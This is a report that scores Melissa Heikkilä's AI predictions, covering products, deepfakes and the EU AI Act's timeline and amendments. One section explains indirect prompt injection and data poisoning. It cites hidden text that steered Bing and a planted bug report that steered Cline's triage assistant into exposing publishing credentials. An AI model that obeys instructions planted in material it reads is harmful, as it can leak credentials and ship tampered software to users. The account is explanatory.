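# Melissa Heikkilä's AI reporting and policy predictions, from MIT Technology Review to the Financial Times

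## Who Melissa Heikkilä is and how her predictions can be scored

Melissa Heikkilä is a journalist who has reported on artificial intelligence (AI) for Politico Europe, MIT Technology Review and, from January 2025, the Financial Times. She writes about AI companies, the harms their products can do and the laws that governments draft in response, above all the European Union's AI Act. Her articles and newsletters contain a fair number of forecasts, some made alone and some with colleagues. Many of them had deadlines that passed well before December 2026, so they can be checked.

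### Career

Heikkilä has a degree in communication and media studies from the University of Helsinki. Talking Biz News, a trade site that follows job moves in business journalism, lists early posts at the student paper Ylioppilaslehti, the daily Helsingin Sanomat and the broadcaster Yle, where she was a news anchor. At The Economist she wrote for the Europe, finance and international sections and later became assistant news editor. At Politico Europe she first covered digital tax, the gig economy, consumer policy and data. During the pandemic she began covering AI from London and anchored the weekly newsletter AI: Decoded. According to her MIT Technology Review biography, Forbes put her on its "30 under 30" list for European media in 2020.

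She moved to MIT Technology Review in May 2022 and became its senior AI reporter. Talking Biz News reported that the Financial Times had hired her as its AI correspondent, starting on 27 January 2025.

Heikkilä's best-known scoop dates from her years at Politico. On 14 April 2021, a week before the European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act, *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* (Heikkilä, 2021) described a draft that Politico had obtained. The draft banned some uses of AI and labelled others "high risk", including software that scans CVs, assesses creditworthiness or helps judges decide cases. Three years later, in the newsletter issue *The AI Act is done. Here's what will (and won't) change* (2024), Heikkilä wrote that she had been "the first reporter to get the scoop" on an early draft. The technology news site Verdict supports her claim, having credited Politico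 with breaking the story in the week it appeared. The scoop was reporting, so it isn't scored as a forecast, but it shows that she had followed the law since its first leaked draft when she later predicted what would become of it.

### Where the forecasts appear

Most of her forecasts come from two formats at MIT Technology Review. One is The Algorithm, a weekly newsletter that Heikkilä wrote under her own byline, often in the first person. Predictions there tend to come up in passing, as she comments on the week's news, and she alone is responsible for them.

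MIT Technology Review's AI writers publish a yearly list of predictions for the coming year, called "What's next for AI". *What's next for AI in 2024* (2024) has four predictions, each with a writer's name at the end. Heikkilä signed the ones on customized chatbots and election disinformation, and her colleague Will Douglas Heaven signed the ones on video and robots. The introduction is unsigned and uses "we" throughout. *What's next for AI in 2025* has the same layout and five predictions, of which Heikkilä signed only the one on AI in science.

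A third text, relevant to regulation, is a policy outlook that MIT Technology Review published on 5 January 2024 and the Boston Global Forum reposted as *What's next for AI regulation in 2024?* (2024). Tate Ryan-Mosley, then a reporter at the magazine, named Heikkilä and Zeyi Yang as co-authors in a column that ran in GovTech as *Four Lessons from 2023 Point to Future of AI*. Heikkilä had covered EU law for years and probably wrote the part on Europe, but that part is unsigned, so it counts as joint work.

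### What the EU AI Act does

The Act sorts AI systems by risk and attaches heavier duties to the riskier ones. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, traces the Act's core to European product safety law, which explains why most of the duties fall on the companies that build AI systems and put them on the market.

The Act bans some uses of AI outright. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, gives social scoring, facial recognition and "nudifier" apps as examples. These labels are broader than the bans. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch points out in *A guide to the AI Act, the EU's new AI rulebook* (2022, updated 2025) that the Act only partly bans police use of face recognition in public spaces. The Act also bans emotion recognition at work and in schools but allows it for police and migration authorities.

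The Act allows high-risk systems only if their developers meet strict requirements on data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness. These systems include AI for recruitment, lending, education, health care and policing, and the Act sets up an EU database of them. AlgorithmWatch's main complaint is that developers decide for themselves whether their system counts as high-risk, which lets them avoid most of the requirements.

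Systems in the next tier down have only transparency duties. A chatbot's users should know they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered media showing a real person saying or doing what they did not) need a label. Everything else, such as spam filters and AI in video games, is largely free of rules. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems used in the EU fall in this last group.

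General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, fit badly into this scheme because the same model can write a poem or screen a job applicant. The 2021 proposal came before the boom in generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch*, described lawmakers scrambling to modernize the bill once the boom began. They ended up with a separate set of rules for general-purpose models. Developers must disclose more about how they trained these models. Developers of the most powerful ones, which the EU thinks could pose a "systemic" risk, must also assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and share figures on energy use. Earlier drafts, and many of Heikkilä's articles, call general-purpose models "foundation models".

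Fines for using a banned system can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Most other breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent.

### From proposal to application

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws of this kind. The Council and the directly elected European Parliament then each work out a position. Negotiators from all three institutions meet in closed talks known as trilogues to settle a common text, which Parliament and the Council must formally adopt. The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly, whereas a directive requires each member state to pass its own law.

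The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021 under the heading *Europe fit for the Digital Age* (2021). Parliament approved its version on 14 June 2023. The trilogues nearly broke down that autumn, when France, Germany and Italy pushed to remove the planned approach to foundation models and Parliament's side walked out. According to *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, two marathon sessions in early December 2023 then produced a political agreement. Meyer (2024) reported in *Here's what's in the EU AI Act, which just got approved* that Parliament passed the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The member states still had to approve it, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

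The Act has entered into force, but each group of duties becomes binding only on its own application date. In 2026 the EU moved some of those dates through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it took effect on 27 July 2026. Another law firm, Lewis Silkin, calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and considers the delay for high-risk systems its most consequential change. The original high-risk dates below come from the European Commission, and the new ones from ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on legal technology.

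| Part of the Act | Original application date | Date after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the 2024 text | February 2025 | Already in application |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Already in application |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Even after a rule starts to apply, it may not be enforced. AlgorithmWatch noted in its 2025 update that the Commission planned no enforcement before August 2026, a year and a half after the bans began to apply. So a prediction that the EU would "have" an AI law by some date could refer to the political agreement, the final vote, entry into force, application or enforcement, which can be several years apart. Scoring it fairly requires working out which one the writer meant.

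### The scoring method

Each forecast gets one of four verdicts:

- Hit: the event happened as the writer described it, by the date given. Where an item in a yearly list gives no date, the deadline is the end of that year.
- Partly right: some parts of the forecast came true and others did not, or the event came late or on a clearly smaller scale.
- Miss: the deadline passed without the event, or the opposite happened.
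- Too vague or too early to score: no observable event could settle the matter, or the deadline still lies beyond December 2026.

MIT Technology Review's writers use a similar scale to score their own predictions. In January 2024 they gave check marks to two of their four bets for 2023 and rated one "half right" and one "too soon to tell". A year later they admitted to one outright error. These self-scores are useful evidence, but they can be generous. The writers counted the 2024 forecast about customized chatbots as correct, arguing that "we were talking about what everyone now calls agents". A stricter reader would judge the forecast by its original wording.

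Much of what looks like prediction in Heikkilä's policy writing describes a bill. In *A quick guide to the most important AI law* (2022), she wrote that the EU's AI Act "would require extra checks" for high-risk uses. The right test of that statement is whether the draft law contained such checks. A few lines earlier, she made a conditional, hedged forecast that the law "could set a new global standard" if the EU succeeded.

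The future tense doesn't reliably distinguish predictions from summaries of a legal text. The January 2024 outlook said most companies would have two years to implement the rules, which was a fair summary of the text negotiators had just agreed. The 2026 amendment later gave makers of high-risk systems more time, but that doesn't make the outlook a failed prediction. The same applies to the 2021 scoop, which gave the maximum fine as €20 million or 4 percent of turnover. Lawmakers later raised the limits in the final Act.

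Heikkilä's own record includes the passages she signed and the newsletters published under her byline alone. Unsigned introductions and co-written articles count as joint work, and sections signed by Heaven are excluded from her record. An expectation she attributes to an interviewee counts as that person's unless she adopts it as her own.

Two sentences from articles Heikkilä co-wrote, published in the first week of January 2024, show how much the wording matters. The introduction to the yearly list has the line "Regulators will grow bolder." The policy outlook, published a day later, contained the prediction that the member states and the European Parliament would formally approve the AI Act "in the first half of 2024".

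The line about regulators has to be scored "too vague" because it does not specify which regulators, by when, or what would count as bold. Someone could cite the adoption of the AI Act a few months later to defend the prediction, or the 2026 decision to postpone the Act's high-risk rules to dispute it.

The line about approval names two bodies, one formal act and a deadline of 30 June 2024, so the forecast would clearly have been wrong if either body had still been debating the text on 1 July. This was possible in January, because France was considering whether it could assemble a blocking minority and the European elections in June left little time. Parliament voted in March. AlgorithmWatch dates formal adoption to May and Lewis Silkin to June, and either date makes the forecast correct. It was a fairly modest forecast, since negotiators had already agreed on the law and the writers were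 setting out the remaining steps.

The rest of the same passage is harder to score. The Act would "kick in fairly quickly" after approval, and "in the most optimistic scenario" some bans "could apply" by the end of the year. A reader can compare these phrases with the dates in the table, but "could" is consistent with the bans arriving in December 2024 or later.

The Brier score is the usual tool for reducing a set of forecasts to one accuracy figure, but it requires a probability for each forecast. The score is the average of (*p* − *o*)² over all forecasts, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

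Neither Heikkilä nor her colleagues attached probabilities to the forecasts in these lists. When she wrote that AI-generated election disinformation "will be everywhere", she may have been 60 percent sure or 95 percent sure. If the forecast failed, the Brier penalty would be 0.36 at 60 percent and about 0.90 at 95 percent, so anyone who fills in the probability afterwards is choosing the score. Treating every "will" as 100 percent is also inadequate, because the Brier score then equals the share of forecasts that failed, and a safe guess about the next step in a legislative timetable counts as much as a risky one about what voters will see online.

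## What she predicted about AI products and harms, 2022 to 2025

### The four bets for 2023

In December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, MIT Technology Review published four "big bets" for the coming year. The blogger Christian, who excerpted the article in a roundup of forecasts, credits it jointly to Heikkilä and Heaven. Regulation was Heikkilä's beat, and Heaven wrote the magazine's feature on AI drug discovery two months later. These facts hint at who wrote what but aren't enough to assign individual bets, so this report treats all four as joint work.

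The first bet was that chatbots would become multimodal, meaning that they would handle images or sound as well as text. The passage that Christian quotes describes being able to ask a chatbot what is in a picture, or to have it draw one and then refine the result in conversation. A year later, MIT Technology Review marked the bet as correct, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini. The bet was clearly right, since ChatGPT began accepting images from users in September 2023 and generating them in October, both before the deadline. The one small error was the prediction that "a single model" would do all this, because ChatGPT at first sent drawing requests to a separate model, DALL-E 3.

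The magazine also judged the prediction of tough regulation, which belongs with Heikkilä's forecasts about the EU AI Act, to be correct. It was less sure about the other two predictions.

Heikkilä predicted that open-source startups would put pressure on Big Tech. A January 2023 issue of The Algorithm (MIT Technology Review, 2023) shows how that might have happened. Alphabet had just announced 12,000 job cuts. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared the moment with the decline of Bell Labs, where managers had cut resources and pushed for quicker returns. If the big AI labs did the same, Stone said, frustrated researchers might leave and the labs could lose their dominance in innovation. The newsletter added that venture capitalists were looking for new startups to fund as crypto faded.

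In January 2024 the magazine called this bet "half right", because the open-source boom had continued but OpenAI and Google DeepMind "still stole the limelight". That still seems fair nearly three years later. The strongest pressure came from China, after the deadline. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download the numbers that determine its behavior. Within days the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single trading day, and MIT Technology Review ran a story headlined *How DeepSeek ripped up the AI playbook*. As of December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months.

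Heikkilä and Heaven's bet that Big Tech would lose ground to younger companies was partly right. The leading public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the first two were startups when Heikkilä and Heaven made the bet. But both startups keep their best models closed and depend heavily on Big Tech's money.

The last bet was that AI would change big pharma for good. The magazine judged it "too soon to tell" in January 2024, since the first drugs developed using AI were "still some years from market". They are closer now. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that it had dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Phase 3 is normally the last stage of testing before a company applies for approval. Insilico says this is the world's first Phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative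 AI.

*英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), a summary of the company's filing by the Chinese financial site 金融界, describes the trial's design. Insilico plans to enroll 320 people at 47 centers in China. Each will take either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors will know which. The main measure is how fast patients' forced vital capacity, the amount of air they can force out after a full breath, declines over the year. The earlier Phase 2a trial had 71 patients and lasted 12 weeks, so it provided little evidence about whether any benefit lasts. The first patients in the new trial will not complete their 52 weeks until September 2027.

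Another drug may reach the market sooner. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the US drug regulator has begun reviewing the psoriasis treatment zasocitinib and should decide in mid-March 2027. The biotech company Nimbus Therapeutics discovered the compound with Schrödinger software that combines physics simulation and machine learning, and sold it to Takeda. Not everyone would call that an AI drug, and Insilico's claim to be first depends on the word "generative". For a prediction about big pharma, zasocitinib is arguably the better evidence, because Takeda, unlike Insilico, is a large drugmaker.

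The bet is too vague to score, and neither drug settles it, because it included no description of what a changed industry would look like. If the test had been an approved drug by the end of 2023, the bet would have failed.

### Customized chatbots

In her first prediction for 2024, Heikkilä wrote that Google and OpenAI were betting on tools that would let people who can't code make "mini chatbots" for their own needs. Her example was a real estate agent who uploads old listings, adds photos and videos of a new property and asks the customized AI to write a description. She expected many more people to tinker with "a million little AI models", and wrote that generative AI "might actually become useful" to people outside tech.

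OpenAI opened its GPT Store on 10 January 2024, six days after the list appeared, and said users had already made more than three million custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs. Google followed in August with Gems, customized versions of its Gemini chatbot for paying subscribers. Both products work mainly through standing instructions that the user writes in plain language. In Heikkilä's prediction, a real estate agent would "fine-tune" a model at the click of a button, which means training it further on new examples. Neither product does that, though the difference hardly matters to the user.

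It's harder to show that ordinary people found these mini chatbots useful. People made three million GPTs, but many may have had no users beyond their makers. Microsoft offered consumers a similar builder in its Copilot assistant but withdrew it in July 2024, months after launch. In October 2025 OpenAI began promoting apps inside ChatGPT built by companies such as Booking.com and Canva. Custom GPTs remained available, but professional developers make these apps, whereas Heikkilä had pictured amateurs building their own chatbots.

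In a January 2025 article scoring its own predictions, MIT Technology Review nevertheless counted this as a correct forecast of agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions and check the results as they go. In an example from the same article, a Google DeepMind product manager asked Mariner, an experimental web-browsing agent, to find a cookie recipe and buy the ingredients. Mariner stalled over which type of flour to choose, used the browser's Back button to reread the recipe, and went on filling the basket.

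Nothing in Heikkilä's forecast resembles this. The real estate agent's chatbot writes a description when asked and then stops. She predicted customization by amateurs, but agents became important because they could carry out longer tasks. Her forecast was partly right about what it did predict, but it doesn't deserve credit for agents. The best argument for the self-score is that OpenAI had presented GPTs in November 2023 as precursors to agents and that their makers could connect them to outside services, but Heikkilä's text mentions neither point.

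### The security warning

The chatbot prediction came with a warning that language models are "easy to hack, especially if they are allowed to browse the web". Heikkilä went further in January 2024, writing that a hack through indirect prompt injection or poisoned data was "only a matter of time".

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document that an AI system later reads. The attack works because a language model receives its user's request and the outside material as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions. Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker adds corrupted examples to a model's training data.

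Heikkilä had been writing about this since at least April 2023, when the examples were mostly demonstrations. In one, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, put invisible text on a personal web page asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to mention cows, and it did.

Cline, a popular AI coding tool, used an AI assistant to sort bug reports from the public. A security researcher showed that text planted in a report could steer the assistant and ultimately expose the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. In February 2026, someone else exploited this weakness to release a tampered version, which stayed online for about eight hours and installed unrequested software on developers' machines.

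That is the sort of attack Heikkilä described, so her warning came true. It was also a safe warning, because "only a matter of time" sets no deadline and later events could confirm it but never refute it. Her more useful claim was that AI systems would become easier to attack as companies let them read outside material, and the Cline case fits that closely.

### Election disinformation

Heikkilä's other prediction for 2024 was headlined "AI-generated election disinformation will be everywhere". A record number of people were due to vote that year, and she cited examples from 2023 as evidence. Two presidential candidates in Argentina had used AI-generated images and videos to attack their opponents, and fake recordings in Slovakia had portrayed a liberal party leader threatening to raise the price of beer. She also expected many more deepfakes because generative AI had made them "stupidly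 easy and accessible".

The headline is a claim about the volume of deepfakes. She was much more careful about their effect, writing that it was "hard to say how much these examples have influenced the outcomes of elections" and that the spread of such material "could have severe consequences" in an already polarized climate. She didn't forecast that deepfakes would swing an election, so evidence that they were scarce counts against her prediction, but evidence that they swung no election doesn't.

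Heikkilä herself reported some of that evidence in September 2024, when she covered a study by Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Stockwell collected news articles and other public reports of AI misuse around three elections between May and August 2024. He found 16 viral cases of AI-generated falsehoods or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. None clearly changed a result. Most of the people who shared the material already held matching views, so it was more likely to harden opinions than to win over undecided voters.

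This method probably undercounts, because it misses fakes that circulated only in private chat groups or that journalists never noticed. But 27 viral cases across three major elections is very few for something that was supposed to be everywhere, and the undercount would have to be enormous for the forecast to be right.

The institute similarly found no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered the result of the US presidential election that November. But it warned that there was little data on what voters saw and how they reacted, and that deceptive AI content had amplified other disinformation and inflamed political debate. These findings give some support to Heikkilä's worry about a polarized climate, but not to her headline.

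Narayanan and fellow Princeton computer scientist Sayash Kapoor challenged the reasoning behind forecasts like this one. In a December 2024 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine Wired had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them. Journalists in Venezuela, for example, had used AI-generated presenters to avoid government retaliation. For the deceptive half, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that producing something similar without AI would usually have cost little, often requiring only an impersonator or ordinary editing software.

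If they are right, Heikkilä's argument that cheaper production would lead to more disinformation had a gap. Convincing lies were already cheap to make, so a further drop in price need not produce many more of them. How much disinformation spreads depends more on how many people want to believe it and pass it on. Journalists collected the 78 cases, and the collection is not a complete count, so it is better evidence of how people used deepfakes than of how many there were. The objection about cost doesn't depend on a complete count, though, and it fits Stockwell's findings about who shared the material.

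In January 2025 MIT Technology Review conceded that "we got it wrong" and wrote that political deepfakes had been "thin on the ground", so the prediction was a miss.

She may have been early rather than wrong. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a fake news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. Connolly won easily. That same month, the US Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an AI-generated video of Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, saying words he had given to a print reporter. The Irish video was plainly disinformation, while the American one is harder to classify because the quotation was real and the video carried a small AI label. Still, a national party organization was using the technique openly.

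The forecast should stay a miss unless a systematic count from the US midterms of November 2026 shows that deceptive fakes reached ordinary voters far more often than in 2024. Such a count would justify raising the verdict to partly right. A handful of prominent cases would not, because she already had a handful in 2023, and her original mistake was reading too much into them.

### Resistance to AI companies

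In December 2023 Heikkilä expected more grassroots resistance to AI companies. The next month, researchers at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a free tool that lets artists alter their images to damage any AI model trained on them. People downloaded it about 250,000 times in five days. Local opposition to data centers also grew. The research project Data Center Watch estimated in 2025 that this opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion in US projects.

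This prediction counts as correct, but "more" is easy to predict when the starting point is small. Many of the data center campaigns are also about electricity bills, water and noise, and would probably have opposed any other large industrial site.

### AI in science

Heikkilä's section of the January 2025 list, "It's boom time for AI in science", began with the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Half of the prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. She explained that proteins had been an ideal target because excellent data on them already existed. She expected more data sets and models built specifically for scientific discovery, and suggested that the next success might come in an area such as materials science.

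Both appeared within months. Microsoft published MatterGen, a model that proposes new materials with requested properties, in January 2025. In May, Meta and its partners released Open Molecules 2025, a set of more than 100 million simulated molecular calculations for training chemistry models. The magazine rightly marked the prediction as correct in its list for 2026. The prediction was fairly safe, though, because Meta had released large materials data sets before Heikkilä wrote it, and she presented it as the continuation of a trend.

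She was more cautious about the "virtual biologist" that would perform every task human biologists do, an idea from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Heikkilä wrote that this was "still a long way away" but that "we might see important steps toward it" in the coming year. Neither statement can be scored, because the first has no date and the second is hedged with "might".

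## What she predicted about the EU AI Act and other regulation

Most of Heikkilä's predictions about laws concern the EU AI Act. Such predictions are easier to check than predictions about products, because a law has an official text and a publication date.

| Date | Author | Forecast | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Heikkilä | Final text at least a year away, compliance years later | Text published July 2024, first bans February 2025 | Hit |
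| May 2022 | Heikkilä | The Act "could set a new global standard" | A few imitators, and the EU delayed its own rules | Too vague or too early |
| December 2022 | Joint, with Heaven | Policymakers would draw up tough rules in 2023 | US executive order in October, EU deal in December | Hit |
| January 2024 | Joint, with Ryan-Mosley and Yang | EU approval in the first half of 2024 | Parliament voted in March, the member states in May | Hit |
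| January 2024 | Joint, as above | Bans could apply by the end of 2024 at best | 2 February 2025 | Too vague |
| January 2024 | Joint, as above | Talks on the AI Liability Directive would probably pick up in 2024 | They stalled, and the Commission gave up on the bill | Miss |
| January 2024 | Joint, as above | US agencies would carry out much of Biden's order | They did, before Trump revoked it | Hit |
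| January 2024 | Joint, as above | The US would grade AI by risk, much as the EU does | Federal agencies did, Congress did not | Partly right |
| March 2024 | Heikkilä | The Act would enter into force in May | 1 August 2024 | Partly right |
| March 2024 | Heikkilä | Bans by the end of 2024 | 2 February 2025 | Partly right |

The table leaves out the compliance periods in the January 2024 outlook, which only summarized the negotiated text.

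### The 2022 timetable

Heikkilä published her guide to the Act on 13 May 2022, while members of the European Parliament and the member states were still amending the bill. The same day, the technology site Dataconomy published *The EU AI Act* (Gülen, 2022), which closely follows Heikkilä's guide. It says that a final text was at least a year away and that companies would not have to comply for several years. Gülen adds that the negotiations might take longer, since the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, took more than four years to negotiate and six to come into force.

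The final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to *The EU AI Act timeline*, a little over two years after the guide. The timetable was right, but "at least a year" is only a lower bound and would also have been right if negotiations had taken much longer.

The comparison with the GDPR turned out to be the more useful part. The GDPR began to apply about six years and four months after it was proposed. The AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems are now due to apply in December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

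### The regulation bet for 2023

MIT Technology Review marked this prediction as correct in January 2024, citing President Biden's executive order of October 2023 and the political agreement on the AI Act that December. A reader might not call either one a tough new regulation, and the Act was not yet binding when the prediction's deadline passed. Ten days after the agreement, Axios' *EU isn't done with its AI Act yet* (2023) reported that there would be no final text until early February and that some parts might not be in force until 2027.

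The executive order had an immediate effect, but mostly on federal agencies. Its main requirement for companies was that developers of the most powerful models report their safety tests to the government. Any president can revoke an executive order, and Donald Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

The prediction should still count as correct. As the magazine summarized it, policymakers would "draw up" tough regulations, and by December 2023 they had. The revocation came more than a year after the deadline, so it doesn't affect the result. China's interim rules for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023 and bound companies immediately, are better evidence than either example the magazine chose. The prediction wasn't especially bold, since the EU had been working on its law since 2021, but it could have failed, because the talks came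 close to collapse in autumn 2023.

### The January 2024 outlook

The policy outlook that the Boston Global Forum reposted also covers the United States. Ryan-Mosley, Heikkilä and Yang wrote that "many items detailed in Biden's executive order will be enacted" during 2024. They were right, as the White House said in October 2024 that agencies had completed every action due in the order's first year, more than 100 in all. The three also expected to hear a lot about the new US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 to test their models. The Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, dropping "safety" from its name.

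The outlook was vaguer about Congress, where it was "not clear" which bills would gain traction. It did predict that the US would grade uses of AI by risk, much as the EU does. This was partly right. In March 2024 the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards to AI that affects people's rights or safety, and in May Colorado passed a law on high-risk systems, but Congress passed nothing comparable. The Trump administration replaced the budget office's memo in 2025 but kept a special category for "high-impact" AI.

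The writers also expected the presidential election to influence the debate on regulation, mainly through whatever harm AI-generated misinformation did during the campaign. Who won the election mattered much more. The Republican platform had promised to repeal Biden's order, so by the summer of 2024 the American half of the outlook clearly depended on the vote.

The clearest failed prediction concerned the AI Liability Directive, a separate EU bill that would have helped people sue over harm caused by AI, for instance by letting courts presume in some cases that a company's fault had led to the damage. The outlook said the directive "will ensure" that victims can get compensation, and that negotiations "will likely pick up this year". Negotiations did not pick up, so the forecast was wrong even with the word "likely". In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal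 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

Victims still have some recourse under a revised Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in October 2024. It treats software as a product and covers goods sold after 9 December 2026. But it deals with defective products, so it does not cover someone whom a hiring algorithm has unfairly rejected, whom the AI Liability Directive might have helped.

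### The March 2024 newsletter

In March, a week after Parliament's vote, Heikkilä wrote in The Algorithm that the Act would enter into force in May and that bans would follow by the end of the year. She gave the timing of the bans without the qualification she and her co-authors had used in January, when they called it "the most optimistic scenario".

Her two errors amount to one, because the bans applied six months after the Act entered into force, which happened 20 days after publication. If the Act had entered into force in May, the bans would have begun in November, as she expected. But the member states did not approve it until 21 May and it was not published until July, so both dates moved back by two to three months. On the day of publication, the London law firm Slaughter and May reported in *EU AI Act published today, enters into force 1st August* that the bans would apply early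 the next year.

Others had made the same guess. Axbom's *EU AI Act timeline* put the first bans "perhaps as early as December 2024". That was the better forecast because it included "perhaps", though the practical difference was about a month. Both of Heikkilä's dates count as partly right because the events happened in the order she gave, but later than she predicted.

Another error in the same newsletter matters more to a reader trying to understand the law. Heikkilä wrote that uses of AI posing a high risk to people's rights, in areas such as health care, education and policing, would be outlawed by the end of the year. The Act allows them under strict conditions. Later in the newsletter she correctly described the new obligations for companies in high-risk sectors, and she had explained the distinction correctly two years earlier, so this looks like careless editing. Still, someone who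 read only the first passage would have expected a ban on uses such as diagnostic software in hospitals.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026 or earlier, according to Hannes Snellman, a Nordic law firm that tracks EU digital laws. The large exception is the rules for high-risk systems, which the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed to December 2027 at the earliest. Parliament gave the Omnibus its final approval on 16 June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 24 July as the publication date, nine days before the high-risk rules were originally due to start.

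The amendment also made the Act stricter in one respect. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists two new bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Neither Heikkilä nor her co-authors had suggested in 2024 that the list of bans would grow.

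The duty to label AI content has been in force since 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis notes that generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to add watermarks, a grace period that has now ended.

HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* explains that since 2 August the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm, has been able to demand information, order changes and impose fines. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the amendment widened the office's role further. It is unclear whether any authority has fined a company under the Act yet. A fine within four months would be quick, since France's data protection authority took about eight to issue the first large GDPR fine, €50 million against Google in January 2019.

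This changes the picture Heikkilä's readers had in 2024 more than the scores reflect. The January outlook predicted new standards for AI in "education, health care, and policing", and her own guide had opened with wrongful arrests and incorrect grades. Most of these uses are high-risk under the Act, but nearly five years after the guide, no company has yet had to meet the requirements for them. The rules for chatbots and large models, which were an afterthought in 2022, already apply.

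The sixteen-month delay will also leave more high-risk systems exempt even after the rules start, because more will be sold before then. The Act does not apply retroactively to systems already in use, as AlgorithmWatch's *AI act* notes. In general, a high-risk system on the market before the rules start is exempt unless its developer later changes it significantly.

### Whether the delay was foreseeable

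Morgan Lewis attributes the postponement to sustained industry pressure and to doubts that the EU could produce the supporting guidance in time. Companies building high-risk systems need technical standards that spell out what "robust" or "sufficiently representative" means in practice. The European standards bodies were supposed to deliver these by April 2025 but were already running late in 2024. The Week's *The EU's landmark AI Act 'rushed' out as countdown begins on compliance* relayed an early warning that the Act would need some 60 to 70 pieces of secondary legislation on a tight schedule.

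There was also a precedent for delay. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 relies on the same kind of product-safety system as the AI Act's high-risk rules, including outside bodies that certify products. There were too few of these bodies, and in 2023 lawmakers extended the regulation's deadlines, in some cases to 2028. A reporter who knew this could reasonably have written in March 2024 that the high-risk rules might be delayed.

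Heikkilä had some of the evidence for such a warning in 2022. Gülen's version of her guide describes requirements that no one could then meet, such as error-free data sets and systems that humans fully understand. Miriam Vogel, who chaired the committee advising the White House on AI, complained that people felt they "actually can't comply" with the draft. Lawmakers later softened the wording on data, but doubts remained about whether companies could comply in time.

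The politics were much harder to foresee. In early 2024 the Commission was celebrating the Act as a world first, and reopening it within two years would have seemed embarrassing. Pressure to reopen it grew after Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness in September 2024 and Trump's election two months later. It would be unfair to fault Heikkilä for not predicting an amending law in 2026, but she can fairly be criticized for treating the later application dates as settled in her 2024 articles, when her 2022 guide had warned that EU lawmaking could drag on. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* asks whether lawmakers should have taken more time over the original text, which suggests that they, like reporters, underestimated the work left after the vote.

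### The Brussels effect

In 2022 Heikkilä wrote that the Act "could set a new global standard" if the EU succeeded. The January 2024 outlook returned to this idea, calling it the Brussels effect, a term coined by Columbia University law professor Anu Bradford. By regulating first, the EU sets rules that the rest of the world ends up following, as happened with the GDPR. The outlook said the EU "hopes to repeat the trick" but did not predict whether it would succeed.

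The Brussels effect takes two forms. It is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules everywhere because running one version of a product is cheaper than running two, and *de jure* when other governments copy the law. *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, an analysis from the Washington think tank Brookings, accepts that the Act will influence systems and laws abroad but expects only a limited Brussels effect, because such influence falls short of setting the world's standard. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that the Act is well designed for export.

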